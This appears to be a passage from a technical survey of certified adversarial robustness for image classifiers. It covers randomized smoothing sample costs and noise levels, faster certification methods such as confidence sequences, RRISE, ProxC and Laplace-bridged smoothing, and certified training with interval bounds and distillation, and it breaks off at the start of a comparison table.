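Each further σ of radius multiplies the number of samples needed by a growing factor, here 17, then 43, then 110. This is because a radius of tσ requires proof that the other classes together have a probability below 1 − Φ(t), which shrinks roughly like e^(−t²/2). If even one sample is classified differently, more samples are needed.

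Raising α, the allowed failure probability, doesn't help much either. Going from 0.1% to 1% raises the ceiling for 100,000 samples from 3.81σ to 3.91σ. Lowering α from 0.1% to 0.01% takes only a third more samples for the same radius. Some methods reach a required radius with fewer samples, but for a procedure that relies on the vote alone, the main way to get a much larger radius is to increase σ.

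### Raising the noise level

For a fixed vote share, doubling σ doubles the radius at no extra cost. But the vote share does not stay fixed, because more noise hides more of the image and the base classifier makes more mistakes. Cohen and colleagues measured the trade-off on ImageNet with 100,000 samples, training a separate base classifier at each noise level:

| σ | Ceiling on the radius | Clean accuracy | Certified at 0.5 | at 1.0 | at 1.5 | at 2.0 | at 3.0 |
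|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.95 | 67% | 49% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 1.91 | 57% | 46% | 37% | 29% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.00 | 3.81 | 44% | 38% | 33% | 26% | 19% | 12% |

Better base classifiers have since raised these accuracies considerably, but the trade-off remains. The zeros are due to the ceiling. With σ = 0.50, no image can have a certified radius of 2.0, however robust it is. For the same reason, the paper's summary table must be mistaken in listing the 19% at radius 2.0 under σ = 0.50, and the detailed results list it under σ = 1.00.

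Because of the ceiling, certifying a radius r with 100,000 samples requires σ of at least r/3.81, and in practice more, since few votes are unanimous. Of the three noise levels tested on ImageNet, the best for each radius was between a third and a half of that radius. On CIFAR-10, where Cohen and colleagues also tried σ = 0.12, the best was between half the radius and the full radius. Neither range is a general rule, so it is worth testing several values on held-out data.

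Larger images tolerate more noise. Averaging each 2 × 2 block of pixels halves the noise level, so a smoothed classifier for small images can be adapted to images twice as wide and twice as high, where it withstands twice the noise and certifies twice the radius. But the larger image has four times as many coordinates, so if the perturbation is spread evenly, the permitted change per coordinate, r/√d, stays the same.

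Noise can also erase a class. In the one-input example, f outputs B between −0.613 and 0.613. With σ = 0.5, B gets 78% of the votes at x = 0, so the smoothed classifier keeps a region for B. With σ = 1, B gets at most 46% of the votes at any input, so the smoothed classifier never outputs B. *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann, 2021) describes this as a general effect: bounded or convex class regions shrink as σ grows, and other regions expand into the space. Smoothing can therefore reduce accuracy mostly on a few classes, which an overall accuracy figure would not show.

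### Why σ cannot simply depend on the input

An image far from any boundary could use a large σ, while one close to a boundary needs a small σ. However, trying several noise levels on each image and reporting the largest radius does not certify the classifier that performs this search, because the radius holds only for a smoothed classifier that uses the chosen σ everywhere. At a perturbed image, the same search might select a different σ, which could change the prediction.

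The problem is severe in high dimensions. The length of a noise vector with d coordinates is almost always close to σ√d. For a CIFAR-10 image, noise with σ = 0.5 has a length of about 27.7, give or take 0.35, and noise with σ = 0.45 has a length of about 24.9. A base classifier could output A at one distance and B at the other, so two neighbouring images with slightly different noise levels could get opposite majorities. Súkeník and colleagues show that when the noise levels differ, the worst-case region is a ball or its complement instead of a half-space, and they calculate how much σ may vary. If A has 99.9% of the votes at an image, their analysis can't certify any neighbour whose σ is less than 0.953 times the image's σ on CIFAR-10, or 0.994 times on ImageNet. These limits apply at distance zero, and a useful radius requires the two levels to be even closer.

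### Dual Randomized Smoothing

Sun, Mao and Vechev (2026), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, avoid this restriction by certifying the choice of σ as well. Their method uses two smoothed classifiers:

1. A noise estimator chooses σ for the input from a short list, such as 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0. The estimator is itself smoothed, with a fixed noise level, so CERTIFY gives a radius R₁ within which its choice cannot change.
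2. An ordinary smoothed classifier predicts the label with the chosen σ, and CERTIFY gives a radius R₂ for the label.
3. The final radius is the smaller of R₁ and R₂.

Every point within R₁ of the input uses the same σ, so the standard theorem applies there unchanged. Either certificate can fail, so each gets half of α. Halving α reduces the radius only slightly, from 2.2900 to 2.2877 at σ = 1 with 99% of 100,000 votes for one class. The loss is larger when R₁ is smaller than R₂ or when the estimator picks a poor σ. Adding a fourth candidate σ, 0.75, lowered certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at every radius reported, possibly because choosing σ and certifying that choice became harder.

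With 10,000 samples, certifying a CIFAR-10 image took 22.58 seconds on one GPU, 60% more than the 14.07 seconds for ordinary smoothing. The main competing method is the cascade from *Multi-scale Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2023), which starts with the largest σ and moves to a smaller one whenever the vote is not decisive enough. It averaged 20.21 seconds, but an image that needs all three noise levels takes 42 seconds. Sun and colleagues point out that the cascade uses the largest σ that passes, which may not be the one that gives the largest radius.

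The table gives certified accuracy in percent. All the base classifiers remove noise from the image before classifying it. The fixed-σ rows use them as supplied, while the cascade and Dual Randomized Smoothing each adapt a component to the method.

| Data and method | Clean | at 0.5 | at 1.0 | at 1.5 | at 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, σ = 0.25 | 86.6 | 57.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, σ = 0.5 | 73.5 | 49.5 | 28.6 | 11.2 | 0 |
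| CIFAR-10, σ = 1.0 | 48.0 | 32.2 | 19.3 | 10.3 | 4.9 |
| CIFAR-10, cascade | 76.5 | 39.2 | 21.3 | 11.4 | 5.3 |
| CIFAR-10, Dual | 70.5 | 45.3 | 24.7 | 12.5 | 6.7 |
| ImageNet, σ = 0.5 | 74.4 | 64.4 | 52.4 | 34.8 | 0 |
| ImageNet, σ = 1.0 | 56.0 | 47.8 | 37.4 | 29.4 | 24.0 |
| ImageNet, cascade | 75.0 | 55.8 | 41.0 | 30.8 | 25.2 |
| ImageNet, Dual | 74.0 | 60.6 | 48.0 | 33.6 | 17.0 |

Dual Randomized Smoothing beats the cascade at radii from 0.5 to 1.5 on both datasets. Its abstract reports relative gains on CIFAR-10 of 15.6% at radius 0.5 and 15.7% at radius 1.0, which correspond to about 6 and 3 percentage points. At radius 2.0 on ImageNet, it does much worse than the cascade, with 17.0% against 25.2%.

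The case for Dual Randomized Smoothing is weaker against a fixed σ. On ImageNet, the better of the two fixed levels beats it at every radius in the table. On CIFAR-10, Dual Randomized Smoothing overtakes the best fixed level only from radius 1.5, and only with the adapted classifier. When both methods use the same unadapted classifier, the best fixed σ is ahead at every radius on both datasets. A fixed σ is therefore the better choice for anyone who needs one particular radius, and it also takes less compute to run. The dual method suits a system that has to offer both good accuracy at small radii and some certificates at large ones. On ImageNet, it scores 4.4 points lower than σ = 0.5 at radius 1.0 but certifies 17% of images at radius 2.0, where σ = 0.5 certifies none.

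Training the estimator also takes computation before deployment, because Sun and colleagues had to find the best σ for each training image by certifying it at every candidate level. For ImageNet, this took 42 hours on 128 GPUs, even with only 100 samples per certificate, while the whole training process for CIFAR-10 took only about 20 GPU-hours. On CIFAR-10, labelling a fifth of the training images with their best σ worked almost as well as labelling all of them.

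Using the extra 60% of certification time to draw more samples would achieve less at large radii. Going from 10,000 to 16,000 samples raises the largest possible radius from 3.20σ to 3.33σ, or from 1.60 to 1.67 when σ = 0.5.

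## Certifying with fewer samples

CERTIFY usually runs 100,000 noisy copies of every input through the network, although a few dozen votes can be enough to determine whether a particular radius holds. Better statistical methods avoid much of this unnecessary sampling and keep the guarantee for each input. Learned and analytic estimates of the vote can require even less computation, but their guarantees are weaker, and some don't cover the deployed classifier.

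### Getting a larger radius from the same votes

The Clopper–Pearson bound is more cautious than α requires. With n votes there are only n + 1 possible counts, and so only n + 1 possible bounds. For most values of p, the bound is too high less often than α allows. Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, removes this slack with a random number w between 0 and 1. If class A has k of the n votes, the new lower bound is the p that solves

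P(more than k votes) + w · P(exactly k votes) = α

Setting w = 1 gives the ordinary bound, and any smaller w gives a higher one. Voráček proves that no other valid interval rules out values below the true p more often. The gain is small. For a unanimous vote, the bound becomes (α/w)^(1/n), so with 100,000 samples and w = 0.5, the largest possible radius rises from 3.81σ to 3.84σ. Redrawing w until the radius looks good would void the guarantee.

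Using the full radius formula, with a separate upper bound for the runner-up, can help more. Voráček splits α between this bound and a lower bound for A. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 1, this raised the average certified radius from 0.50 to 0.61 with the same votes. This method can also certify inputs where A wins with less than half of the vote.

### Why an ordinary interval cannot stop early

The Clopper–Pearson bound has error probability at most α only if the bound is computed once, at a sample size fixed in advance. This guarantee does not cover drawing votes one at a time, recomputing the bound after each, and stopping once it is high enough.

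Suppose that A's true share is exactly one half, so that no positive radius follows from it, and α is 0.1%. Ten votes out of ten push the bound above one half. This happens with probability 1/1,024, or 0.098%, so a single check at n = 10 keeps the chance of a false certificate below α. If the procedure continues after a failed check, 13 votes out of 14 also push the bound above one half. Sequences that reach this count without having passed at ten votes add 10/16,384, or 0.061%, which brings the chance of a false certificate to 0.16% after 14 votes. If the checks continue forever, that chance tends to 100%, because the vote share keeps fluctuating and eventually falls outside any interval of fixed confidence.

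Drawing more votes after 100,000 turn out to be too few is invalid for the same reason, since the first test has already used up α.

### Confidence sequences

A confidence sequence gives an interval after every vote, and with probability at least 1 − α, all the intervals contain p. Sampling can therefore stop at any time, for any reason, and the guarantee still holds.

The simplest construction divides α among the checks. Voráček checks only when the number of votes reaches a power of two, and allows the check at 2ᵏ votes a failure probability of α/(k(k + 1)), so the shares add up to α over all k. Between checks, the last interval remains valid. At 131,072 votes the share is α/306. Because the width of the interval grows only with the square root of log(1/α), with α = 0.001 this smaller share makes the interval about 35% wider than one computed once at that sample size.

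A second construction uses a betting game. To test whether A's share could be some value p₀:

1. Start with a wealth of 1.
2. Before each vote, estimate A's share as q = (k + ½)/(t + 1), where A has won k of the t votes so far.
3. Stake a fraction q of the wealth on A and the rest against A. A vote for A multiplies the wealth by q/p₀, and any other vote multiplies it by (1 − q)/(1 − p₀).
4. Reject p₀ as soon as the wealth reaches 1/α.

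If A's share really is p₀, the expected multiplier at each step is

p₀ · q/p₀ + (1 − p₀) · (1 − q)/(1 − p₀) = 1

so the game is fair whatever q is. Ville's inequality then limits the probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/α to at most α. Statisticians call such a wealth an e-process: a non-negative quantity whose expected value is at most 1 at any stopping time if the hypothesis is true. The values of p₀ that the game has not yet rejected form the confidence sequence.

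To decide whether a radius r holds, only p₀ = Φ(r/σ) matters. For r = σ this is 84.1%. With α = 0.001, the betting test certifies after 55 unanimous votes, while a test planned for a fixed number of votes needs 40. The 15 extra votes are the price of being free to stop at any time. The table shows roughly how many votes the test needs if they arrive in proportion to A's true share:

| A's true share | Votes needed | Does radius σ hold? |
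|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30 | no |
| 80% | 1,800 | no |
| 84% | 2.1 million | no |
| 90% | 720 | yes |
| 99% | 70 | yes |

Nearly all the computation goes to inputs whose vote share is close to the threshold. In practice, users cap the number of votes per input and leave any input still undecided at the cap uncertified.

Voráček measured the average number of samples needed to decide whether CIFAR-10 images have a given ℓ2 radius, with σ = 1. The comparison method, from Horváth and colleagues, uses 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 120,000 samples in turn and allots a quarter of α to each attempt.

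| Radius | Horváth and colleagues | Union bound | Betting | Betting, retrained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,976 | 635 | 531 | 2,206 |
| 1.25 | 3,593 | 2,557 | 2,169 | 1,665 |
| 2.0 | 4,623 | 2,670 | 2,130 | 3,932 |

The betting method's average sample counts are 25 to 190 times smaller than the customary 100,000. At radius 0.5, retraining the same architecture quadrupled the average count, probably because more images ended up near the threshold. A speedup measured on one network may therefore not carry over to another. In *Halt Fast!* (2026), Cullen, Montague and Rubinstein report that a sequential test reduced the number of samples 20-fold.

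These savings apply when checking whether a single given radius can be certified. Finding the largest certifiable radius for each input requires a precise estimate of p, which takes many samples under any stopping rule. Voráček needed about 21,000 samples per image to get the betting sequence's interval narrower than 0.03, and about 200,000 to narrow it to 0.01.

### Reusing votes after a model update

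A network that has been compressed or slightly retrained usually agrees with its predecessor on most noisy copies. If the two disagree on at most a share ζ of the copies, the share that the new network classifies as A is at least the old share minus ζ. Ugare and colleagues use this kind of bound in *Incremental Randomized Smoothing Certification* (2024).

Bounding a disagreement rate near zero takes few samples. Suppose 100,000 copies have shown A's old share to be at least 95%, and the old and new networks agree on all of 1,000 fresh copies. With α = 0.001, ζ is then at most 0.7%, so the new share is at least 94.3% and the radius is 1.58σ, down from 1.64σ. Certifying the new network from scratch with 1,000 copies, with A getting 95% of the votes, would give only 1.44σ. The two failure probabilities add up, so the new certificate has a failure probability of 0.2% unless one tightens both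 tests.

### How much radius fewer samples cost

For a fixed number of samples and a vote share not too close to 100%, the radius falls short of its limit by about

3.09 σ √(p(1 − p)/n) / φ(Φ⁻¹(p))

at α = 0.001, where φ is the derivative of Φ. The shortfall shrinks with the square root of n, so a hundredth of the samples makes it ten times larger. How much that matters depends on the input. When 99% of the votes go to one class, 1,000 samples still certify 85% of the limit, but closer votes lose more. These radii, in units of σ, come from the exact Clopper–Pearson bound:

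| Vote share | No limit | 100,000 samples | 1,000 samples | 100 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.13 | abstains |
| 80% | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.39 |

If vote shares were spread evenly between 50% and 100%, the average radius would be about 2% below its limit with 100,000 samples, 6% with 10,000, 20% with 1,000 and 50% with 100.

*Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (EMNLP 2025) reports using two to three orders of magnitude fewer samples. To apply smoothing to models that answer in text, it sorts their answers into classes, such as harmful and harmless. Under the even-spread assumption, cutting the samples from 100,000 to 1,000 reduces the average radius by about a sixth, which many users could accept. A further cut to 100 reduces it by about half, so it suits only users who need just a small radius.

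Certified accuracy at radius zero is a poor test of such savings, because it hardly depends on the sample count. In *RRISE* (Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues, 2026), ordinary smoothing scored 71.0% on CIFAR-10 with 500 samples and 70.9% with 10,000. One of the paper's comparison methods makes the early-stopping error. It draws samples in batches, stops when more seem unlikely to help, and then applies an ordinary Clopper–Pearson bound to the votes. It used 7,281 samples per CIFAR-10 image instead of 10,000, but the stated failure probability isn't guaranteed when the stopping time depends on the votes.

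### Predicting the vote with a second network

RRISE trains a surrogate network to predict the vote from the clean image in one forward pass. Park and colleagues first run 10,000 noisy copies of every training image through the base classifier and record each class's share of the votes. The surrogate starts as a copy of the base classifier, and they retrain its last layer to match these shares.

A predicted share q has no guarantee by itself. Conformal calibration supplies one by measuring how far the surrogate overshoots on held-out images:

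1. For each of M held-out images, compute q, and use noisy copies to find a lower confidence bound on the true share of the predicted class.
2. Subtract the bound from q to get the overshoot.
3. Sort the M overshoots and let δ be the one at position (M + 1)(1 − γ), rounded up. With 999 images and γ = 5%, this is the 950th smallest.
4. For a new image, use q − δ as the lower bound on the vote share, and σΦ⁻¹(q − δ) as the radius if q − δ is above one half.

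If the new image comes from the same source as the held-out ones, its overshoot is equally likely to take any of the M + 1 places in the combined ranking, so it exceeds δ with probability at most γ. The failure probability of the confidence bounds in step 1 is added to γ.

This guarantee is marginal, meaning that it limits the average error rate over inputs. If one class makes up 5% of the images, a method that is wrong about every image of that class and right about all others satisfies a 5% guarantee. Ordinary smoothing limits the failure probability to at most α for each input, however unusual. A marginal guarantee also stops holding if the new inputs no longer resemble the calibration set.

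Park and colleagues report certified accuracy at radius zero:

| Dataset | Smoothing, 10,000 samples | RRISE, one forward pass |
|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | 87.6% | 87.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 70.9% | 70.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 34.8% | 33.9% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 28.0% | 27.4% |

Both columns use a failure level of 25%, where smoothing normally uses 0.1%. At stricter levels δ grows quickly. Since q cannot exceed 1, the vote-share bound cannot exceed 1 − δ, which limits the radius of every image. The reported values of δ imply these approximate maximum radii, with σ = 0.25 for CIFAR-10 and 0.10 for the other two:

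| Dataset | 25% failure level | 10% | 5% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.51 | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.10 | 0.02 | none | none |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.01 | none |

On CIFAR-100 at the 5% level, δ is 0.57, so no image can have a bound above one half and certified accuracy must be zero. Yet Park and colleagues report 33.91%, the same figure as at every other level. The published accuracies must therefore include images without a positive calibrated radius, which their definition excludes. They look more like the surrogate's plain accuracy, and they don't show that RRISE matches smoothing as a certifier.

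RRISE certifies that the smoothed classifier keeps its label around a clean image, but the deployed system returns the surrogate's label. The surrogate is an ordinary network, so an attacker's small perturbation may change its label even where the smoothed classifier's label stays the same. The calibration doesn't cover this case, because an attacked image is not a fresh draw from the source of clean images. The system would still have to take a vote to return the certified label.

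### Approving easy inputs with a single noisy copy

*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) presents ProxC, which allows for attacked inputs in its calibration. ProxC takes the label from a vote over 50 noisy copies of the input. It then runs the network on one more noisy copy and approves the label at a chosen radius r if the network's score for that label is above a threshold λ.

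To set λ, Zargarbashi and colleagues run ordinary smoothing on a few hundred unlabelled calibration images. Images that smoothing certifies are safe to approve. For the rest, they count how many a given threshold would approve, and pick the lowest threshold that satisfies

(1 + number of uncertified images approved) / (n + 1) ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) − r/σ)

where n is the number of calibration images and α is now the tolerated rate of false approvals, 5% by default. The right-hand side is lower than α to allow for an attack. Because the approval test sees a noisy copy, a perturbation of length r can raise the probability of approval only by a limited amount, by the same theorem that gives the smoothing radius. A rate at this lower level on clean images therefore stays below α on perturbed ones.

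The correction becomes severe as r grows. With σ = 0.5, the permitted rate on clean images is 1.6% at radius 0.25 and 0.41% at 0.5. Since the left-hand side is at least 1/(n + 1), small calibration sets can't meet a very low limit. The table gives the minimum calibration set size and compares results for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with those from 2,000-sample smoothing. The last column is for a version that runs the full smoothing certificate whenever the single-copy test rejects an image.

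| Radius | Calibration images needed | Smoothing, certified accuracy | ProxC alone | Speedup with fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 36 | 56.1% | 48.5% | 2.4× |
| 0.25 | 62 | 53.6% | 41.7% | 1.9× |
| 0.50 | 244 | 47.6% | 28.0% | 1.3× |
| 0.75 | about 1,200 | 41.1% | none | none |

Zargarbashi and colleagues used at most 500 calibration images on ImageNet, which explains the failure at radius 0.75. By the same formula, radius 1.0 would need about 7,500 images.

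They also report that ProxC alone certifies 1,950 times faster. That figure compares one forward pass with 1,950 and leaves out the 50 passes for the label. Including them, ProxC takes 51 passes instead of 2,000, about a 39-fold reduction. A variant called ProxC-A uses one noisy copy for both the label and the approval, but its guarantee covers only that randomised prediction.

With the fallback, the system certified 72.35% of images at radius 0.14, compared with 70.06% for smoothing. The 2.29-percentage-point difference equals the measured rate of false approvals, so it is not a gain in robustness. The guarantee is still only marginal, because nothing checks the images that the single-copy test approves. Replacing the fixed 2,000 samples with a sequential test could reduce the fallback's computation, but Zargarbashi and colleagues leave this to future work.

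A calibration that takes more computation improves certified accuracy at larger radii. ProxC-H uses 20,000 noisy copies of each calibration image but still needs only one copy for the approval test. With a vision transformer on ImageNet, it reached 42.1% certified accuracy at radius 0.5, compared with 34.0% for the basic version and 51.6% for smoothing. At radius 0.75, where the basic version certified nothing, it reached 35.1%, compared with 48.2% for smoothing.

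The 5% limit applies to all inputs, approved or not, so the share of approvals that are false can be higher. On CIFAR-10 at radius 0.12, smoothing could not certify 12% of the cats and deer that ProxC approved, compared with 4% of the ships. The errors cluster just above the threshold. Test images with scores between 0.66 and 0.88 had a false-approval rate of 10–11%, while the highest-scoring tenth had a rate of 0.1%. These counts treat every image that smoothing fails to certify as unsafe, so fewer predictions may actually be open to attack. Setting a separate threshold for each class would make the error rates more similar across classes but would need more calibration images.

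The limit also holds only on average over possible calibration sets, and a user has just one. With 500 calibration images from CIFAR-10 and a radius of 0.25, the false-approval rate on clean images varied by about 0.6 percentage points around its mean of 1.6%. A larger set reduces this variation. Such an error rate may be acceptable for auditing a large dataset, but is much harder to accept where an attacker can choose which image to submit.

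### Replacing the network with a linear approximation

Laplace-Bridged Smoothing (LBS), from Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, avoids noisy forward passes altogether. It approximates the part of the network before the last layer by its tangent at x:

φ(x + ε) ≈ φ(x) + Jε

Here φ(x) is the list of features that the last layer receives, and J is the matrix of its derivatives at x. If ε is Gaussian, the class scores of this linearised network are approximately Gaussian too. LBS adds uncertainty about the last layer's weights, then converts the result into a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over lists of class probabilities that sum to 1. It draws samples from that distribution, counts how often class A has the highest probability, and applies a Clopper–Pearson bound to the count. Each draw involves only one number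 per class, so it takes almost no computation.

The confidence bound is on A's share of the Dirichlet draws, but the smoothing theorem is stated for A's share of the real network's votes. Drawing more samples narrows the interval around the Dirichlet share but doesn't reduce the gap between the two shares.

A one-input network shows how far apart they can be. Suppose A's lead over B is

1 − 10 ReLU(x − 0.1)

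so the network outputs A for every x below 0.2. At x = 0 and σ = 1, A gets 57.9% of the real votes, and the true robust radius of the smoothed classifier is 0.2. The tangent at x = 0 is flat, so in the linearised network A leads by 1 everywhere and wins every vote. With 100,000 samples that gives a radius of 3.81, which is 19 times too large.

The approximation assumes a short noise vector, but on CIFAR-10 noise with σ = 0.5 has a length of about 28. Lin and colleagues report that LBS gives stronger certified robustness than ordinary smoothing on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, without training on noisy images. This result calls for caution if both methods use the same network and σ. With 100,000 samples, ordinary smoothing already estimates a typical vote share closely, so a much larger radius from LBS means that the surrogate's share is higher than the real one.

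Lin and colleagues also report speedups of up to 494 times on small devices such as the Raspberry Pi 4, and offer a theoretical justification for the certificate's validity. The radius is sound only if that justification bounds the approximation error at each input, including the error from the Dirichlet conversion. Running ordinary smoothing on a sample of inputs with the same network and σ tests this directly. If the upper confidence bound on an input's real vote share falls below the lower bound from LBS, LBS has overstated the vote share, and its radius for that input has no valid proof.

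## Training a network to have large certified radii

Ordinary training minimises the cross-entropy loss on the training images. For an image of class y, this loss is

log(1 + Σ exp(−lead of class y over class i))

with the sum running over the wrong classes i. The loss depends only on the scores at the image itself, so the decision boundary can pass very close to the image without raising it. As a result, certified radii tend to be close to zero whichever certificate one uses. Training can lower the loss by scaling up the weights, which increases the margin and the Lipschitz constant together. It does nothing to keep the intervals of bound propagation narrow. And a network that has never seen heavy Gaussian noise often misclassifies the noisy copies that smoothing relies on.

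To get larger radii, training has to reduce the worst loss within a ball around each image:

max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of the loss at x + δ

Computing this maximum is as hard as exact verification. Adversarial training replaces it with the loss at the worst perturbation an attack can find, which is a lower bound on the maximum. The resulting networks are hard to fool but also hard to certify. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) reports results for an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255. The network classified 73.3% of test images correctly under AutoAttack, a standard suite of attacks, but branch and bound certified only 1.2% of the first 500 images, with a limit of 600 seconds per image. Certified training instead uses an upper bound on the worst loss, or a mixture of the two bounds.

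### Rewarding margin in a Lipschitz network

Brau and colleagues warn that a 1-Lipschitz network trained without regard to margin gives certified radii that are valid but close to zero. The simplest remedy is to train with the hinge loss, max(0, √2 · ε − margin), which is zero exactly when the image has a certified radius of at least ε.

A smoother version subtracts an offset m, typically √2 · ε, from the correct class's score and divides all scores by a temperature t before computing the cross-entropy. Multiplying the result by t gives, for two classes,

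t · log(1 + exp((m − margin)/t))

As the temperature t approaches zero, this loss becomes the hinge loss. Training at a higher temperature keeps enlarging margins that already meet the target m. With m = 0.6 and a margin of 0.8, the loss falls by 0.018 per unit of extra margin when t = 0.05, and by 0.45 when t = 1. This fits Brau and colleagues' report that higher temperatures improve certified accuracy at large radii but reduce clean accuracy.

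GloRo, another method they describe, adds an extra class ⊥ to the network's outputs, with the score

F_⊥ = runner-up's score + √2 · L · ε

Training then applies ordinary cross-entropy to all the outputs, including the extra class ⊥, which has the highest score exactly when the certified radius is below ε. Suppose L = 1, ε = 0.5, the correct class scores 2.0 and the other two score 1.4 and 0.3. The margin is 0.6 and the radius is 0.424. The class ⊥ scores 1.4 + 0.707 = 2.107, the highest of the four, so the image doesn't count as certified at 0.5. Including ⊥ raises the loss from 0.55 to 1.05. It also raises the gradient on the runner-up's score from 0.32 to 0.58, because lowering that score lowers ⊥'s score too. If L is not fixed, gradient descent also reduces L.

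Enlarging the certified radius of one image may shrink that of another. If two images with different predictions are a distance D apart, their certified balls cannot overlap, so their radii add up to at most D. EMMA, an extension of GloRo, sets the margin according to the current runner-up class, so that training requires a large radius against the class that is actually close. The logit-annealing loss of Lai and colleagues weakens the pressure to increase margins that already comfortably exceed the target, which leaves more of the network's capacity for other images.

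### Training on interval bounds

IBP training computes a lower bound on each lead over the whole ball and puts these bounds into the cross-entropy formula, which gives an upper bound on the worst loss. In the earlier one-input example, the IBP bound on the margin was 0.5 − 2ε, or −1.5 at ε = 1, although the true margin never falls below 0.5. The IBP loss is therefore 1.70, while the exact worst loss is 0.47. Gradient descent can remove this excess by finding weights that keep the intervals narrow, which is why networks trained this way are easy to certify.

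Starting at the full radius usually fails. In a new network the intervals widen at every layer, and the quickest way to reduce the loss is to shrink the weights until the network barely responds to its input. Gowal and colleagues therefore increased ε gradually over hundreds of epochs (passes through the training set) while changing the loss from clean to certified:

κ · clean loss + (1 − κ) · IBP loss, with κ falling from 1 to 0

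Later work shortened this schedule by initialising the weights so that the intervals don't grow with depth and by adding batch normalisation. CROWN-IBP uses intervals for the hidden layers and a CROWN backward pass for the final bound. It moves to pure IBP as ε grows during training.

Training with plain IBP has usually produced better networks than training with tighter bounds. One explanation is that tighter bounds can change abruptly as the weights change. Take an unstable ReLU with output h, whose input y lies between −1 and u. CROWN's area rule uses the lower line h ≥ 0 when u = 0.99 and h ≥ y when u = 1.01. A tiny change in the weights can therefore make the lower bound on h jump from 0 to −1, while the IBP bound stays at 0. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) cites a second explanation from Mao and colleagues,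 which is that training with IBP makes the network's own interval bounds tighter, while training with other relaxations does not.

Neither explanation means that tight relaxations are inherently worse for training. De Palma cites work showing that networks trained with them can represent more functions, as well as attempts to smooth the optimisation.

### Mixing attacks with intervals

Pure IBP training costs a lot of clean accuracy, because it penalises the network for perturbations that don't exist. The best recent methods combine the IBP loss with the loss at an attacked image. MTL-IBP takes a weighted average:

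(1 − α) · loss under attack + α · IBP loss

CC-IBP averages the leads before computing the loss. Suppose there are two classes, the lead is 0.5 under attack, the IBP bound on the lead is −20 and α = 0.01. The pure IBP loss is 20, the MTL-IBP loss is 0.67 and the CC-IBP loss is 0.56. The loss under attack alone is 0.47, so even a 1% weight on the IBP bound has a noticeable effect when the bound is this loose.

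SABR applies IBP to a box of radius τε, with τ between 0 and 1, instead of the full ball of radius ε. It places this box around an attacked image and keeps it inside the full ball. Setting τ = 0 gives adversarial training, and τ = 1 gives ordinary IBP training.

These mixed losses are not upper bounds on the worst loss, so a low value does not prove that the network is robust. The network has to be certified after training by a verifier, which is often slow. An MTL-IBP network for CIFAR-10 had a certified accuracy of 51.4% at a radius of 2/255 with incomplete verification and 63.2% with branch and bound, which is slower. At 8/255, branch and bound added less than a percentage point.

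Melis and colleagues use a loss that combines intervals with attacks in a similar way. They tested eight interval weights between 0.0005 and 0.05 on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. Lowering the weight improved clean accuracy and accuracy under attack. Certified accuracy also improved at first, then fell sharply as the weight decreased further.

### Learning from an adversarially trained teacher

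Two methods from 2026 also train the network to imitate an adversarially trained teacher with the same architecture. De Palma's CC-Dist adds a penalty to CC-IBP for the squared distance between the student's features and the teacher's features on the clean image. Features here are the inputs to a network's last layer. CC-Dist computes the student's features with the same mixture of attack and intervals as its scores. Averaged over six runs on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the penalty raised clean accuracy from 79.8% to 81.6% and certified accuracy from 63.5% to 64.4%. At 8/255, clean accuracy rose by one point, but certified accuracy did not change significantly. Teachers without adversarial training gave worse results.

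AD-CERT, from Melis and colleagues, replaces the attack term in MTL-IBP with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the student's class probabilities on the attacked image are from the teacher's on the clean image. This gives each lead a finite target. If the teacher gives one class 80% and another 10%, the first class's target lead over the second is log 8, or about 2.08. Ordinary labels set no such target, because a larger lead always lowers the loss.

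Melis and colleagues report certified accuracy up to 5.4 percentage points higher than CC-Dist's. The 5.4-point gain is on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, where their method reaches 65.2% and their own reproduction of CC-Dist reaches 59.8%. The published CC-Dist result is 64.6%, which would reduce the gain to 0.6 points. They suggest that more tuning and a different teacher might close some of the gap.

### Why one reported configuration can mislead

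All these methods trade clean accuracy against certified accuracy, so comparing one configuration of each method depends on the trade-off chosen for each. AD-CERT has higher certified accuracy and CC-Dist has higher clean accuracy, which doesn't show that either method is better. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, propose comparing Pareto fronts instead. A configuration is on a method's Pareto front if no other configuration of that method is at least as good on both measures and better on one.

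Their protocol has four steps:

1. Run a Bayesian search for each method that tunes all the training settings together, including the learning rate, the schedule, the training radius and the attack. Use three random seeds with 100 training runs each.
2. Score each network by its clean accuracy and by the share of images that fast, incomplete verifiers can certify.
3. Merge the fronts from the three seeds and keep one network from each group of near-duplicates.
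4. Run α,β-CROWN on the remaining networks, with up to 1,000 seconds per image.

The search also excludes networks with very low clean or certified accuracy. It scores networks with incomplete verifiers, so it may miss settings that would score well only with branch and bound, such as those with a small interval weight.

The table gives clean accuracy followed by certified accuracy, in percent. Each retuned row is a single point from the fronts of Kaulen and colleagues. The other rows are published results that Melis and colleagues collected. SortNet is a 1-Lipschitz network for the ℓ∞ norm.

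| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
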